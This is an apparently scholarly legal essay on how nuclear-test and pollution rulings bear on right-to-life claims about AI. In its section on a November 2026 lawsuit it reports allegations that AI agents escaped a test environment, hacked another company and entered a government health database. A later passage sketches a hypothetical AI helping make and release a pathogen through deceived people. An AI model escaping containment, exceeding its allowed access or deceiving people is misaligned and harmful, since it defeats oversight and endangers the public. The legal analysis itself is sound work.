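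Strict legal rules mattered most in the Luxembourg case, where the court excluded the applicants simply because they shared the danger with everyone else in Polynesia. The 1966 cut-off also removed the strongest part of L.C.B.'s complaint, which concerned the failure to measure her father's dose. But the victim test did not stop the Port Hope residents, and the German court relaxed the exhaustion rule for the woman who feared the collider.

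A more generous rule would have changed the result for McGinley and Egan, who would have won on Article 8 if one more judge had agreed with Judge Pekkanen. Under such a rule, Bordes and Temeharo would probably have got a hearing but lost on the facts. The Dutch complainants in *Aalbersberg* would probably have lost even if the Committee had not required the threat to be imminent.

Some claims deserved to lose, most clearly the collider case, followed by *Aalbersberg*. Scientific findings at Mururoa since 1996 also suggest that the last French tests did not endanger people in Tahiti. L.C.B. was seriously ill, but later research has not established the link she needed. Port Hope is the main counterexample, because the clean-up has since had to move so much waste. McGinley and Egan also had a good claim, as *Roche* later showed.

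The failed claims are also a poor sample of the harm done by nuclear tests. People who were small children on the islands nearest Mururoa before 1975 have a much stronger case than adults in Papeete in 1995, but they were exposed before France accepted individual complaints. Americans downwind of Nevada could not complain to the Committee because the United States has never joined the Optional Protocol. The record is therefore weak evidence of how a well-documented claim from a heavily exposed community would do.

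None of the four explanations covers all the cases. In most of the defeats, uncertainty counted against the claimant. Scientists disagreed about the atolls, and the complainants lost. Nobody had measured L.C.B.'s father's dose, so the Court relied on the government's general readings. The Canadian judges stopped the cruise missile case because nobody could predict the Soviet reaction.

The French compensation law supports this interpretation, since the success rate of claims under it depended mainly on whether claimants got the benefit of the doubt. Port Hope is an exception because the Committee never ruled on the danger. The collider case is also an exception, because a claimant should not win by inventing a doubt.

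### What changed in *Cannavacciuolo*

In January 2025 the European Court of Human Rights made the state bear more of the uncertainty. The case concerned the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires"), 90 municipalities around Naples and Caserta with almost three million inhabitants. Criminal groups, businesses and individuals had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste there for decades, much of it hazardous. The court's official summary of the judgment, *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), lists five associations and 41 individuals as applicants. Some of the individuals had cancer or had lost relatives to it, while others were not ill.

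Italy argued that cancer has many causes and that each applicant had to prove, with clear scientific evidence, that the waste had caused the illness. The same argument had defeated many radiation claims. The Court postponed this objection to the merits stage, as the European Commission of Human Rights had done in *L.C.B.* The Court then rejected it.

The Court first considered the danger as a whole and asked whether there was a "real and imminent" risk to life, where "real" means serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable. Italy did not dispute that dioxins and heavy metals are dangerous. The authorities had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s, and had learned from a parliamentary inquiry in 1996 that cancer rates were rising in parts of the region. Studies in 2004 and 2005 had not shown a definite link with the waste, but the Court thought they raised credible concerns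 that needed investigation.

"Imminent" was harder to satisfy, because nobody could say when, or whether, a particular resident would fall ill. The Court found the risk imminent because the applicants had lived for a long time in places the state itself had listed as polluted, and the pollution was continuing and unavoidable. On this approach, the exposure has to be close, but the death may be decades away. Sommardal (2025), in *A Landmark Judgment*, accepts that this allows a rather remote idea of imminence, but considers it an important answer to the difficulties people face in pollution cases.

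Having found such a risk, the European Court of Human Rights did not consider it "necessary or appropriate" to make applicants prove what had caused a particular illness. Its best argument was that investigating the danger is itself part of the state's duty. If scientific uncertainty cancelled the duty, a government could avoid it by never investigating. The Court had not applied this reasoning to the missing dose records in *L.C.B.*

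The Court then found that Italy had violated the right to life. The government took its first general measure to map the pollution only in December 2013, two years after the US Navy had issued precautions to its personnel in the area. Eight years later, officials had still not assessed some of the land. In 1997, a former member of a criminal group had also told Parliament about the systematic burial of hazardous waste, but Parliament kept this testimony secret until 2013.

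In its *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to draw up a comprehensive strategy. It also called for an independent monitoring body and a public information platform.

A commentary on the blog Strasbourg Observers describes this as the first pollution case in which the Court found a violation of Article 2. It argues that the Court applied the standards on causation and diligence from its private-life cases to the right to life. This is a change from *Brincat v. Malta* (2014), an asbestos case in which the Court held that Article 2 did not protect workers who had asbestos-related conditions but not the fatal cancer that asbestos causes.

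The judgment is more consistent with *L.C.B.* than Sommardal's contrast between them suggests. In the Italian case, everyone accepted that the substances in the waste could kill people exposed to them, and the open question was whether they had harmed these applicants. L.C.B. could not show that the kind of exposure she complained of was dangerous to a child at all. The Court still cites her case as authority for the state's duty to protect life and has not said the result was wrong.

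### Limits of the new approach

Only seven of the individual applicants got a ruling on the merits. The Court rejected claims from people who lived outside the 90 listed municipalities, even where listed ones surrounded their town, saying it had too little evidence that their towns were polluted. But it also found that Italy had failed to investigate the pollution properly, so the state's failure still prevented some people from getting a ruling on the merits. Sommardal makes a similar criticism. A resident of an unlisted town would first have to get the authorities to add it to the list, or find independent measurements of the pollution.

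People who had moved away, or whose relatives had died, had six months to complain once they knew enough to do so. The Court held that they had known enough by the end of 2013 and had missed the deadline. The same deadline would be a serious obstacle for nuclear test veterans, who left the test sites decades ago.

The Court also postponed its decision on damages. Its ruling lets applicants establish a violation without proving what made them ill, but it is not yet clear whether they can get compensation for an illness without that proof. A finding that the state neglected a danger could lead to a clean-up and better information, while the families in the arithmetic example still could not claim for a death.

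Not every pollution case now falls under the right to life. In *L.F. and Others v. Italy* (May 2025), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for people living near a foundry based on the right to private life. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Andrea Saccucci scores again Strasbourg Court over large scale industrial pollution*, the Court did not examine the right to life separately, mainly because it distinguished the case from *Cannavacciuolo*. The Court may therefore reserve its new approach for pollution that is unusually widespread, illegal and long neglected.

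The five associations in *Cannavacciuolo* could not complain on behalf of their members. The Court had allowed associations to do so in climate cases in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), but it refused to extend that exception to other environmental harm. Judge Krenc agreed with the result but doubted that climate change and pollution are so clearly separate, since pollution also spreads and may burden future generations.

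The Human Rights Committee is not bound by any of this, but it has also become more open to such claims. For instance, it has admitted climate complaints from people on low-lying islands. In 2019 it found that Paraguay had violated the right to life after a farmer exposed to pesticides died and his neighbours fell ill.

### Which nuclear claims might now end differently?

Of these claims, Port Hope's has the best chance of succeeding. The residents lived beside waste that the state had already identified, their exposure was continuing, and nobody disputed that radon can cause lung cancer. A body that followed *Cannavacciuolo* would not ask whether any resident was ill.

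It would also examine the remedies more closely. The European Court held that lawsuits for damages were inadequate against continuing pollution, and it expects a government to show that a remedy works in practice. Canada had named several lawsuits that the complainant could bring, but the decision gives no example of such a lawsuit getting radioactive waste moved. An injunction is a better remedy than damages, though, so the claim about Eldorado's own site might fail again.

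The complaint would have been harder to win on the merits in 1982 than a similar one would be now. Canada had started cleaning up within about a year of discovering the contamination, while Italy took about two decades to respond systematically. By the late 1990s, most of the waste was still in the town and there was no agreed place to put it, so Canada's delay would have looked much worse.

McGinley and Egan would probably win today on access to their records. *Roche* had already established most of what they would need, and in *Cannavacciuolo* the Court went further by requiring the authorities to inform the public without waiting for requests. The former workers in *Tauira* would have a similar claim if the authorities did refuse them their medical files. Their claim that radiation from the old tests was still violating their right to life would be harder to win, because most had presumably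 left Mururoa long before they complained.

Bordes and Temeharo might get a hearing today, since disagreement among experts is a weaker reason for refusing one than it was. They would still have to show a serious and ascertainable risk in Papeete, and the later evidence suggests there wasn't one. L.C.B. would probably lose again for lack of proof that a father's exposure can cause his child's leukaemia. If France had exploded the same bombs in the open air in 1995, people on the nearest islands would have had a much stronger case under the new approach, provided someone had measured the fallout.

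*E.W.* and *Aalbersberg* would almost certainly end the same way. The Italian applicants were breathing polluted air and living on contaminated land, whereas a missile in storage exposes nobody to anything harmful unless something goes wrong. Nobody can measure the probability of nuclear war the way a laboratory can measure dioxin.

Someone who lives next to Volkel air base today might do better with the narrower complaint that the Dutch government has not told residents what to do if there is an accident with a nuclear bomb. The government would reply that it cannot discuss weapons whose presence it neither confirms nor denies. The Court accepts that some secrecy is legitimate, but in the Italian case it objected to how long the secrecy had lasted and how much it covered.

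## What the nuclear cases predict for claims about AI

Neither the Human Rights Committee nor the European Court of Human Rights appears to have ruled on whether a state must protect people's lives from advanced AI. Campaigners have brought related cases in national courts, mostly against AI companies and mostly on other legal grounds. The early results resemble those in the nuclear cases. Judges have questioned the claimant's standing or called the subject a matter for policymakers, without deciding how dangerous the technology is.

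### Claims so far

India's Supreme Court came closest to hearing a right-to-life claim about AI. Narendra Kumar Goswami, who represented himself, argued that Indian governments' unregulated use of AI, for example in welfare and policing, violated several constitutional rights, including the right to life and personal liberty under Article 21. Shrivastava (2026), in *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*, reports that three judges declined to take up the petition on 13 August 2026. The Chief Justice said that the issue was "highly technical", that the judges were not experts, and that the issue belonged to the "policy domain". The court gave no view on the merits. At the hearing, Goswami pressed for a list of the high-risk AI systems that central government ministries use or plan to use. Ordering a government to produce a list takes no technical expertise, so the judges'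 lack of expertise was a weak reason to decline that request.

In Kenya, three activists asked the High Court to halt "high-risk" AI systems. They relied on rights such as privacy, equality and dignity rather than the right to life. iAfrica reports that the judge refused to halt any systems before hearing from the government and set a full hearing for February 2026.

Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii resident, asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company showed it had adequate safety measures. Hunt had first tried to get the state legislature to create an Office of AI Safety, according to Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. OpenAI replied that public nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" and that Hunt was raising policy issues, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments*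 (2025). In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* that Hunt lacked standing, which is roughly the American counterpart of victim status. The court let Hunt rewrite four of the five claims, and Hunt filed a new version the next month.

Members of the protest group Stop AI made a form of right-to-life argument when they chained the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco office. One of them claimed a "right of necessity" to stop "an imminent threat to our lives", according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. In June 2026 a jury convicted a 68-year-old protester, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026). The Dutch doctor who sat down on the road to the Woensdrecht missile base was also unsuccessful.

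Claimants who can point to a death are in a stronger position. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes a father's suit against Google alleging that its Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to kill himself. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer law. The state's Department of Legal Affairs accuses Altman of "utter disregard for the risk to human life".

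### The November 2026 suit

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, notes that Congress has not yet regulated AI, though this may change now that Democrats have won control.

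Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI found out days later. Other agents got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs then quote the companies' leaders on the danger of catastrophe and argue that the companies have no reliable way to control what they build.

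The suit rests on a California law against unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including AI systems' recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No defendant had filed a response by the day after the plaintiffs sued.

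This law has its own version of the victim test. Since 2004 a private plaintiff has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice. Someone whose only complaint is that AI might kill her cannot sue under it. An organisation sometimes can, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that staff time spent responding to an unlawful practice may count as a loss. The four groups might therefore get a hearing because of their staff costs rather than because of the risk that AI will kill people.

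American law gave them few better options. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Constitution does not generally oblige the government to protect people from private violence, and American courts do not treat the Covenant as directly enforceable. A ruling in San Francisco will therefore not settle what the right to life requires. But if the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, it could reveal internal risk assessments for claimants elsewhere to use.

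### Does the right to life cover AI?

Much of the UN Human Rights Committee's 2018 comment on Article 6 would apply to AI, although it does not discuss AI in general. The Committee requires states to supervise private companies whose activities can kill people. It also tells them to regulate companies on their territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad. Its examples of disasters that states should plan for include "massive cyber-attacks" that disrupt essential services.

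The Committee was strictest about autonomous weapons, which it said states should not develop or operate unless their use has been shown to comply with Article 6. That puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapons. *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence* (Gomes Beirão and Wouters, 2024) examines such weapons under the right to life, including their use by police. The Committee has not adopted a similar rule for powerful civilian models, though one would greatly change the cases below.

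Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the fullest argument that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which says that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. They regard it as a general principle of international law and note that the Committee told states to heed it when protecting the environment. They argue that the right to life must be effective in practice, so precaution must also apply to other grave and uncertain threats. The resulting duty would include licensing and supervising AI development, as the European Court requires for other dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes.

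The argument is weakest where it moves from the environment to AI. The Committee mentioned precaution in a paragraph on environmental damage and could have put it in the general part of its comment if it had wanted a general rule. In addition, the European rulings on waste sites and reservoirs concerned dangers that engineers understood well.

Druzin and colleagues also rely on *Billy v. Australia*, in which the Committee considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from AI.

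The precautionary argument would be stronger if it shifted the burden of proof to developers. Judge Christopher Weeramantry proposed such a shift in 1995, when New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its case about French nuclear tests. He reasoned that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. But he was dissenting, and in 2010 the Court declined to reverse the burden in a dispute over pulp mills. Druzin and colleagues concede that the idea does not have enough international support.

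Other scholars state the duty in more general terms. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) write that people have a right to have their governments protect them from catastrophic AI harm. They cite the Committee's comment and the European Court's *Osman* judgment on policing. They ask whether an AI system with legal rights could still have an off-switch, so they do not discuss who could bring a claim. Sancin, a law professor in Ljubljana, introduces a Slovenian research project on what the right to life requires of states that develop or use AI.

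UN officials have also begun to condemn the danger of AI in general terms, much as the Committee condemned nuclear weapons in 1984. In *HRC63*, a speech to the Human Rights Council, UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Türk (2026) said that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity" and called for agreed red lines and independent verification. The Dutch and Tahitian complainants lost even though the Committee, which decided their cases, had made a stronger statement about nuclear weapons.

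### Private developers and public duties

France and Britain exploded their own bombs, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. The state's duty not to kill people therefore matters less, except for military and police systems, and most claims would have to rest on its duty to regulate. Governments have wide discretion over how to carry out this duty, and the Committee does not require measures that would burden them disproportionately. A claimant has to identify a reasonable measure that the state failed to take. "Supervise AI properly" is too vague, while "require companies to report break-ins by their AI agents within three days" might be specific enough.

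Private ownership also lets the state reply that the claimant should sue the company. Canada used this argument successfully over the seven private waste sites at Port Hope. Every suit against a developer makes the argument more plausible, even if the claimant loses on the facts. But if courts keep dismissing such suits for lack of standing, as in Hawaii, claimants can argue that the remedy is not available in practice. L.C.B. overcame this objection because no British veteran or relative had ever won damages.

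Neither complaint system covers the two leading AI powers. The United States does not accept complaints to the Committee, and China has never ratified the Covenant. People can complain about other governments, but it is unclear whether those living abroad can. The Committee's comment supports letting them do so. Jamali's *Caution and Silence* explains that the International Court of Justice avoided the question in its 2025 opinion on climate change. The European Court refused in 2024 to let young people in Portugal bring a climate claim against 32 other countries. It would probably also refuse a claim against the United Kingdom from a Brazilian who fears a model being developed in London.

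### Three complaints and their chances

The table gives rough chances that a well-prepared claimant would win at the Committee or the European Court within the next few years. The prediction about extinction is the most certain because several nuclear decisions support it. The others could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points because they apply rulings about radiation, waste and chemicals to software.

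| Complaint about the state | Likely result | Main nuclear ruling | Chance of a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| It permits training that may cause human extinction | Inadmissible | *E.W.* | 2% |
| It ignored specific warnings before a deadly incident | Violation of the right to life | *L.C.B.*, on what officials knew | 65% |
| It had only general warnings before such an incident | No violation | *L.C.B.* | 20% |
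| It withheld test results from a person exposed to the system | Violation of the right to private life | *McGinley and Egan* | 65% |
| It never demanded any test results | Probably no violation | *McGinley and Egan* | 35% |

### Permission to train a dangerous model

Suppose a woman in London complains that Britain lets a company there train a model that may cause human extinction. She would go to the European Court, because Britain has not joined the Optional Protocol.

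The size of the risk should not defeat her claim. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, she has a 1 per cent chance of dying that way, assuming she is still alive when it happens. That is forty times the 1 in 4,000 risk in the earlier example of 100,000 people exposed to radiation. A regulator who found that a factory exposed each neighbour to a 1 per cent risk of death would close it.

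Her difficulty is that everyone else faces the same 1 per cent risk. If "specific to each of them" in *E.W.* means only that she must personally face a serious danger, she qualifies by proving the figure, but if the danger must single her out, she can never qualify. Under the Committee's 2018 comment, a country's general conditions can make deportation unlawful in the most extreme cases, and she could argue that no general danger is more extreme than extinction.

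The European Court has moved a little in her direction, but probably not far enough. In the Swiss climate case *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), it allowed an association to complain about a danger that everyone shares. But it rejected the complaints of the four individual women who also complained, because they did not qualify as victims, and it decided the case on the right to private life rather than the right to life. According to *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland*, a commentary on the judgment, even this went too far for Judge Eicke, who thought the effects of climate change "plainly too remote" to engage the right to life. The Court has since refused to extend the exception for associations to pollution, so it is unlikely to extend it to AI.

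An older nuclear case also counts against her. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), people living near a nuclear power station objected to the renewal of its licence. The Court held that they had not shown a serious, specific and imminent danger to themselves, so they had no right even to have a court hear their objections. Her claim is weaker than theirs because they lived near the source of the danger they alleged.

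She would also have to show that British action could make a difference. The Dutch Supreme Court held in *Urgenda* that a state can't escape responsibility for climate change by pointing to other countries' emissions, because every tonne adds to the problem. AI risk may not add up this way. If five companies in three countries are close to building a dangerous system, stopping one of them might only delay the danger by a few months, or could even increase it if that company is the most careful. Britain could argue that its citizens are safer if friendly countries stay ahead, an argument President Trump also makes about the United States and China. The Canadian coalition against cruise missile tests lost because nobody could predict how rival governments would react.

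### What the developers' warnings prove

The woman in London could cite warnings that AI companies have published about their own products. The nuclear complainants lacked this kind of evidence. France insisted that its tests were safe, and Britain's defence ministry told Kenneth McGinley that his radiation exposure was "ZERO".

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. A Google DeepMind paper that year described harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and called human-level AI plausible by 2030. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote all three statements. In 2023 Altman and many other technology leaders signed a statement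 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Other estimates are much lower. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. In a 2023 survey of nearly 2,800 AI researchers, the median answer was 5 per cent for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Both sets of estimates predate today's systems. The law professor John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, sees "no consensus" that AI poses an existential risk and thinks it is premature to regulate AI for that reason. Even 0.38 per cent is about fifteen times the risk in the radiation example, although part of it falls after many of today's adults will have died of other causes.

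These numbers are personal judgements that nobody can check against a record of past extinctions, and people mean different things by them. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include outcomes in which most people survive. Companies list remote dangers in stock market filings partly so that investors cannot sue later. Quotations can also mislead. The plaintiffs in San Francisco present Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" as an announcement, but Hunt, who was suing Altman's company, conceded that Altman was probably joking.

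In a human rights case, the warnings would be better evidence of what the government knew than of how likely the disaster is. Britain could not claim that nobody had warned it, and it also signed the 2023 international declaration at Bletchley Park, which acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm from advanced AI. But the claimant must still prove a real risk, and a judge may discount an estimate given without a method.

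An American judge has already excluded testimony on AI extinction scenarios, in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that when Musk's lawyer called the scenarios "real risks", the judge replied, "I believe you may believe that". The dispute was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the scenarios were presumably irrelevant. A court deciding whether AI is dangerous could hardly exclude them for that reason.

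### Would the forecasts fare like the atoll and the collider?

In *Bordes*, the Committee treated disagreement among scientists as enough to reject the claim that Mururoa might collapse. If it treated AI the same way, a claim about extinction would fail at once, because experts disagree about AI at least as sharply as geologists disagreed about the atoll.

The German court's approach in the collider case would help the claimant more. The court asked first for a coherent account of the danger, and only then for a probability, which could be very low if the disaster was large enough. The woman who feared the collider relied on unpublished physics, but a claimant worried about AI could cite leading researchers and the developers themselves. The claimant could also point to events in 2026 that show part of the mechanism, in which agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations'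 computers without instructions to do so.

The collider's defenders could also point to the safe record of cosmic rays. Nothing comparable exists for machines more capable than people.

The later steps are less well supported. The claimant would have to explain, in enough detail for others to test, how we could get from an agent that breaks into a database to one that kills everybody. For example, an AI system could help design a pathogen, obtain the materials through accounts it controls, and release it through people it has paid or deceived. Experts could examine each step separately. If the claimant says only that a superintelligence would find a way, a court can't test her claim, even if she is right.

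A German court would probably accept a well-argued account of the danger from AI as coherent, a test the collider claim failed. But the court would intervene only if the state had done nothing or its measures were obviously inadequate. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. This may not be enough, but it would be hard to argue that nothing has been done. If an American company trains the model, the court could also rely on its 1983 missile ruling and say that Germany does not control the decisive choice.

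### A deadly incident that officials could foresee

A claim about a past death avoids most of these problems. Suppose a company's AI agent breaks into an Australian hospital's computers and changes the settings of its drug pumps, and two patients die. The national regulator had received two reports in the previous six months that the same model had entered hospital systems, but had done nothing. One patient's widow complains to the Human Rights Committee, whose procedure Australia accepts.

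She has suffered a personal loss, so imminence is irrelevant. The hospital's computer logs may show what the agent did minute by minute, whereas no test could show whether radiation had caused a veteran's tumour. As in *L.C.B.*, the central question would be what officials knew and what they could reasonably have done about it. The British officials had reassuring measurements, but this regulator had two warnings. The Committee has already held Paraguay responsible for failing to enforce its pesticide rules against private farms, and a failure to act on reports about hospital computers would be similar.

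She could still lose if she skipped national remedies, because she would normally have to sue the company or the regulator first. If she won full damages and the state admitted its failure, the Committee might have nothing left to decide. Her chances would also be much lower if the regulator had known only that AI agents sometimes misbehave. An official can't work out from a general warning which hospital to protect or what to order a company to do, so the table lists her chances in that version as about 20 per cent.

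Causation is harder to prove when someone dies by suicide after talking with a chatbot. The Committee asks states to take adequate measures to prevent suicides, especially among vulnerable people, so these deaths fall within Article 6. A record of the conversation survives, but it can't establish whether the person would have died anyway. If chatbots had caused thirty out of a hundred such deaths, each of the hundred families could still be unable to prove that their relative's death was one of the thirty, much as in the radiation cases.

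If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, the state would point out that a criminal had chosen to kill. This defence would be weaker than in the German missile case, because states have police on their own territory and control over companies there, and the Committee expressly requires them to protect people from terrorist groups. The claimant would need to show that officials knew the model could help someone make such a weapon and left it freely available.

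### Missing risk information

Claims about information have the best record in the nuclear cases. McGinley and Egan narrowly lost, but their case established a duty to let people find out what a hazardous activity may have done to them, and that duty helped Thomas Roche win in 2005.

A similar AI claim might concern a public health service that uses a chatbot to decide which callers need an ambulance. Government testers find that it misses one heart attack in fifty, and ministers keep the result secret. A man whom the chatbot told to stay at home later learns that his heart is damaged, and he asks for the findings. He would not have to prove that the advice caused the damage, because he used the system, it may have harmed him, and the state has information that would help him find out whether it did. A court would probably find that the state had violated his right to private life, rather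 than his right to life.

If nobody tested the chatbot, the man would have to argue that the state should have produced the information itself. *L.C.B.* gives that argument little support, since the lack of a dose measurement for the applicant's father helped Britain. The European Court's 2025 judgment on the waste around Naples, *Cannavacciuolo*, is more helpful because it treated investigating a danger as part of the duty to protect life. But the authorities there already had years of credible warnings. The man's chances would be considerably better if officials had ignored one serious complaint about the chatbot.

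A member of the public who demands a company's assessment of extinction risk would have a much lower chance of success, perhaps 10 per cent. She has no particular connection to the model, the company rather than the state holds the document, and some of its contents could help people misuse the system. A state may legitimately keep instructions for making a pathogen secret, but it would have less reason to withhold a summary of how likely the testers thought a disaster was. Goswami's failure to get even a list of government AI systems suggests that some courts will treat such requests as policy disputes too.

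### Courts, legislatures and treaties

The best argument for involving courts is that other institutions may act too late or not at all. Hunt went to court only after bills in Hawaii had failed, and Congress has largely left the companies to regulate themselves. Yuval Shany, who led the drafting of the Committee's 2018 comment, said that states must deal with the causes of a threat because it is impossible to intervene "at the very last minute". A court can also order companies and governments to produce documents, which matters when those creating the danger hold most of the evidence about it. It can examine whether the government assessed a risk it knew about and had reasons for what it did, without deciding whether AI is good or bad.

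Judges also have good reasons to refrain from banning a technology. If AI finds treatments for diseases, delaying it would also lead to deaths, and a patient waiting for a treatment could bring her own right-to-life claim against a ban. A court hears the parties before it and has no good way to compare the lives a ban might save with those that delay might end. In *Urgenda* the Dutch judges could enforce a minimum cut in emissions that governments had already endorsed, but there is no agreed limit on how much risk an AI company may impose. A national court's order would also have no force abroad. The Dutch courts declined to stop the cruise missiles planned for Woensdrecht, which were later kept out by a treaty between the two countries that had such missiles.

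On balance, legislatures, or governments negotiating treaties, should decide whether anyone may train a potentially catastrophic model. Courts are well placed to enforce existing safeguards and to hear cases about deaths and secrecy. But the argument for leaving the decision about training to legislatures is much weaker if they never make it. A court could then reasonably order a government to assess the risks properly and explain its policy, without telling it what to conclude.

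### Lessons for claimants

Securing records should come before bringing lawsuits. In 1958, British officers decided not to take blood samples from most men because the results might later help a claimant, and a company could also decide not to keep logs. Hospitals, utilities and individuals who use AI systems can keep their own records of the date, the version of the model and what it did. Campaigners can press for laws that require companies to report incidents and preserve logs for decades. They could also ask for a presumption of causation where a company has destroyed its logs or never kept them. The compensation laws for nuclear tests already presume causation where proof of dose is missing.

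A few people with a particular exposure strengthen a claim more than thousands of signatures do. The 6,588 Dutch complainants did no better in Geneva than two residents of Tahiti. A patient at a hospital that an AI agent has attacked, or a resident whose water supply it has interrupted, can show a particular exposure that a general opponent of AI cannot. A claimant who fears a future disaster should bring at least one qualified expert who has answered the main arguments that the system is safe.

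The Port Hope complainant spent five years writing to officials, and the Committee still told her to sue. A claimant should ask the regulator in writing for a specific measure, challenge a refusal in court, and keep evidence of every delay. The deadline for applying to the European Court of Human Rights is now four months after the final national decision. Waiting for years, as the complainants in *Aalbersberg* did, makes it hard to argue that a danger is urgent.

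Claimants should ask for an order modest enough for a court to grant. Judges are more likely to order a government to publish a test result, investigate an incident or prepare for a massive cyber-attack than to stop five companies from building new models. A modest claim cannot remove a risk of extinction, but it could produce the evidence that a larger claim would need.
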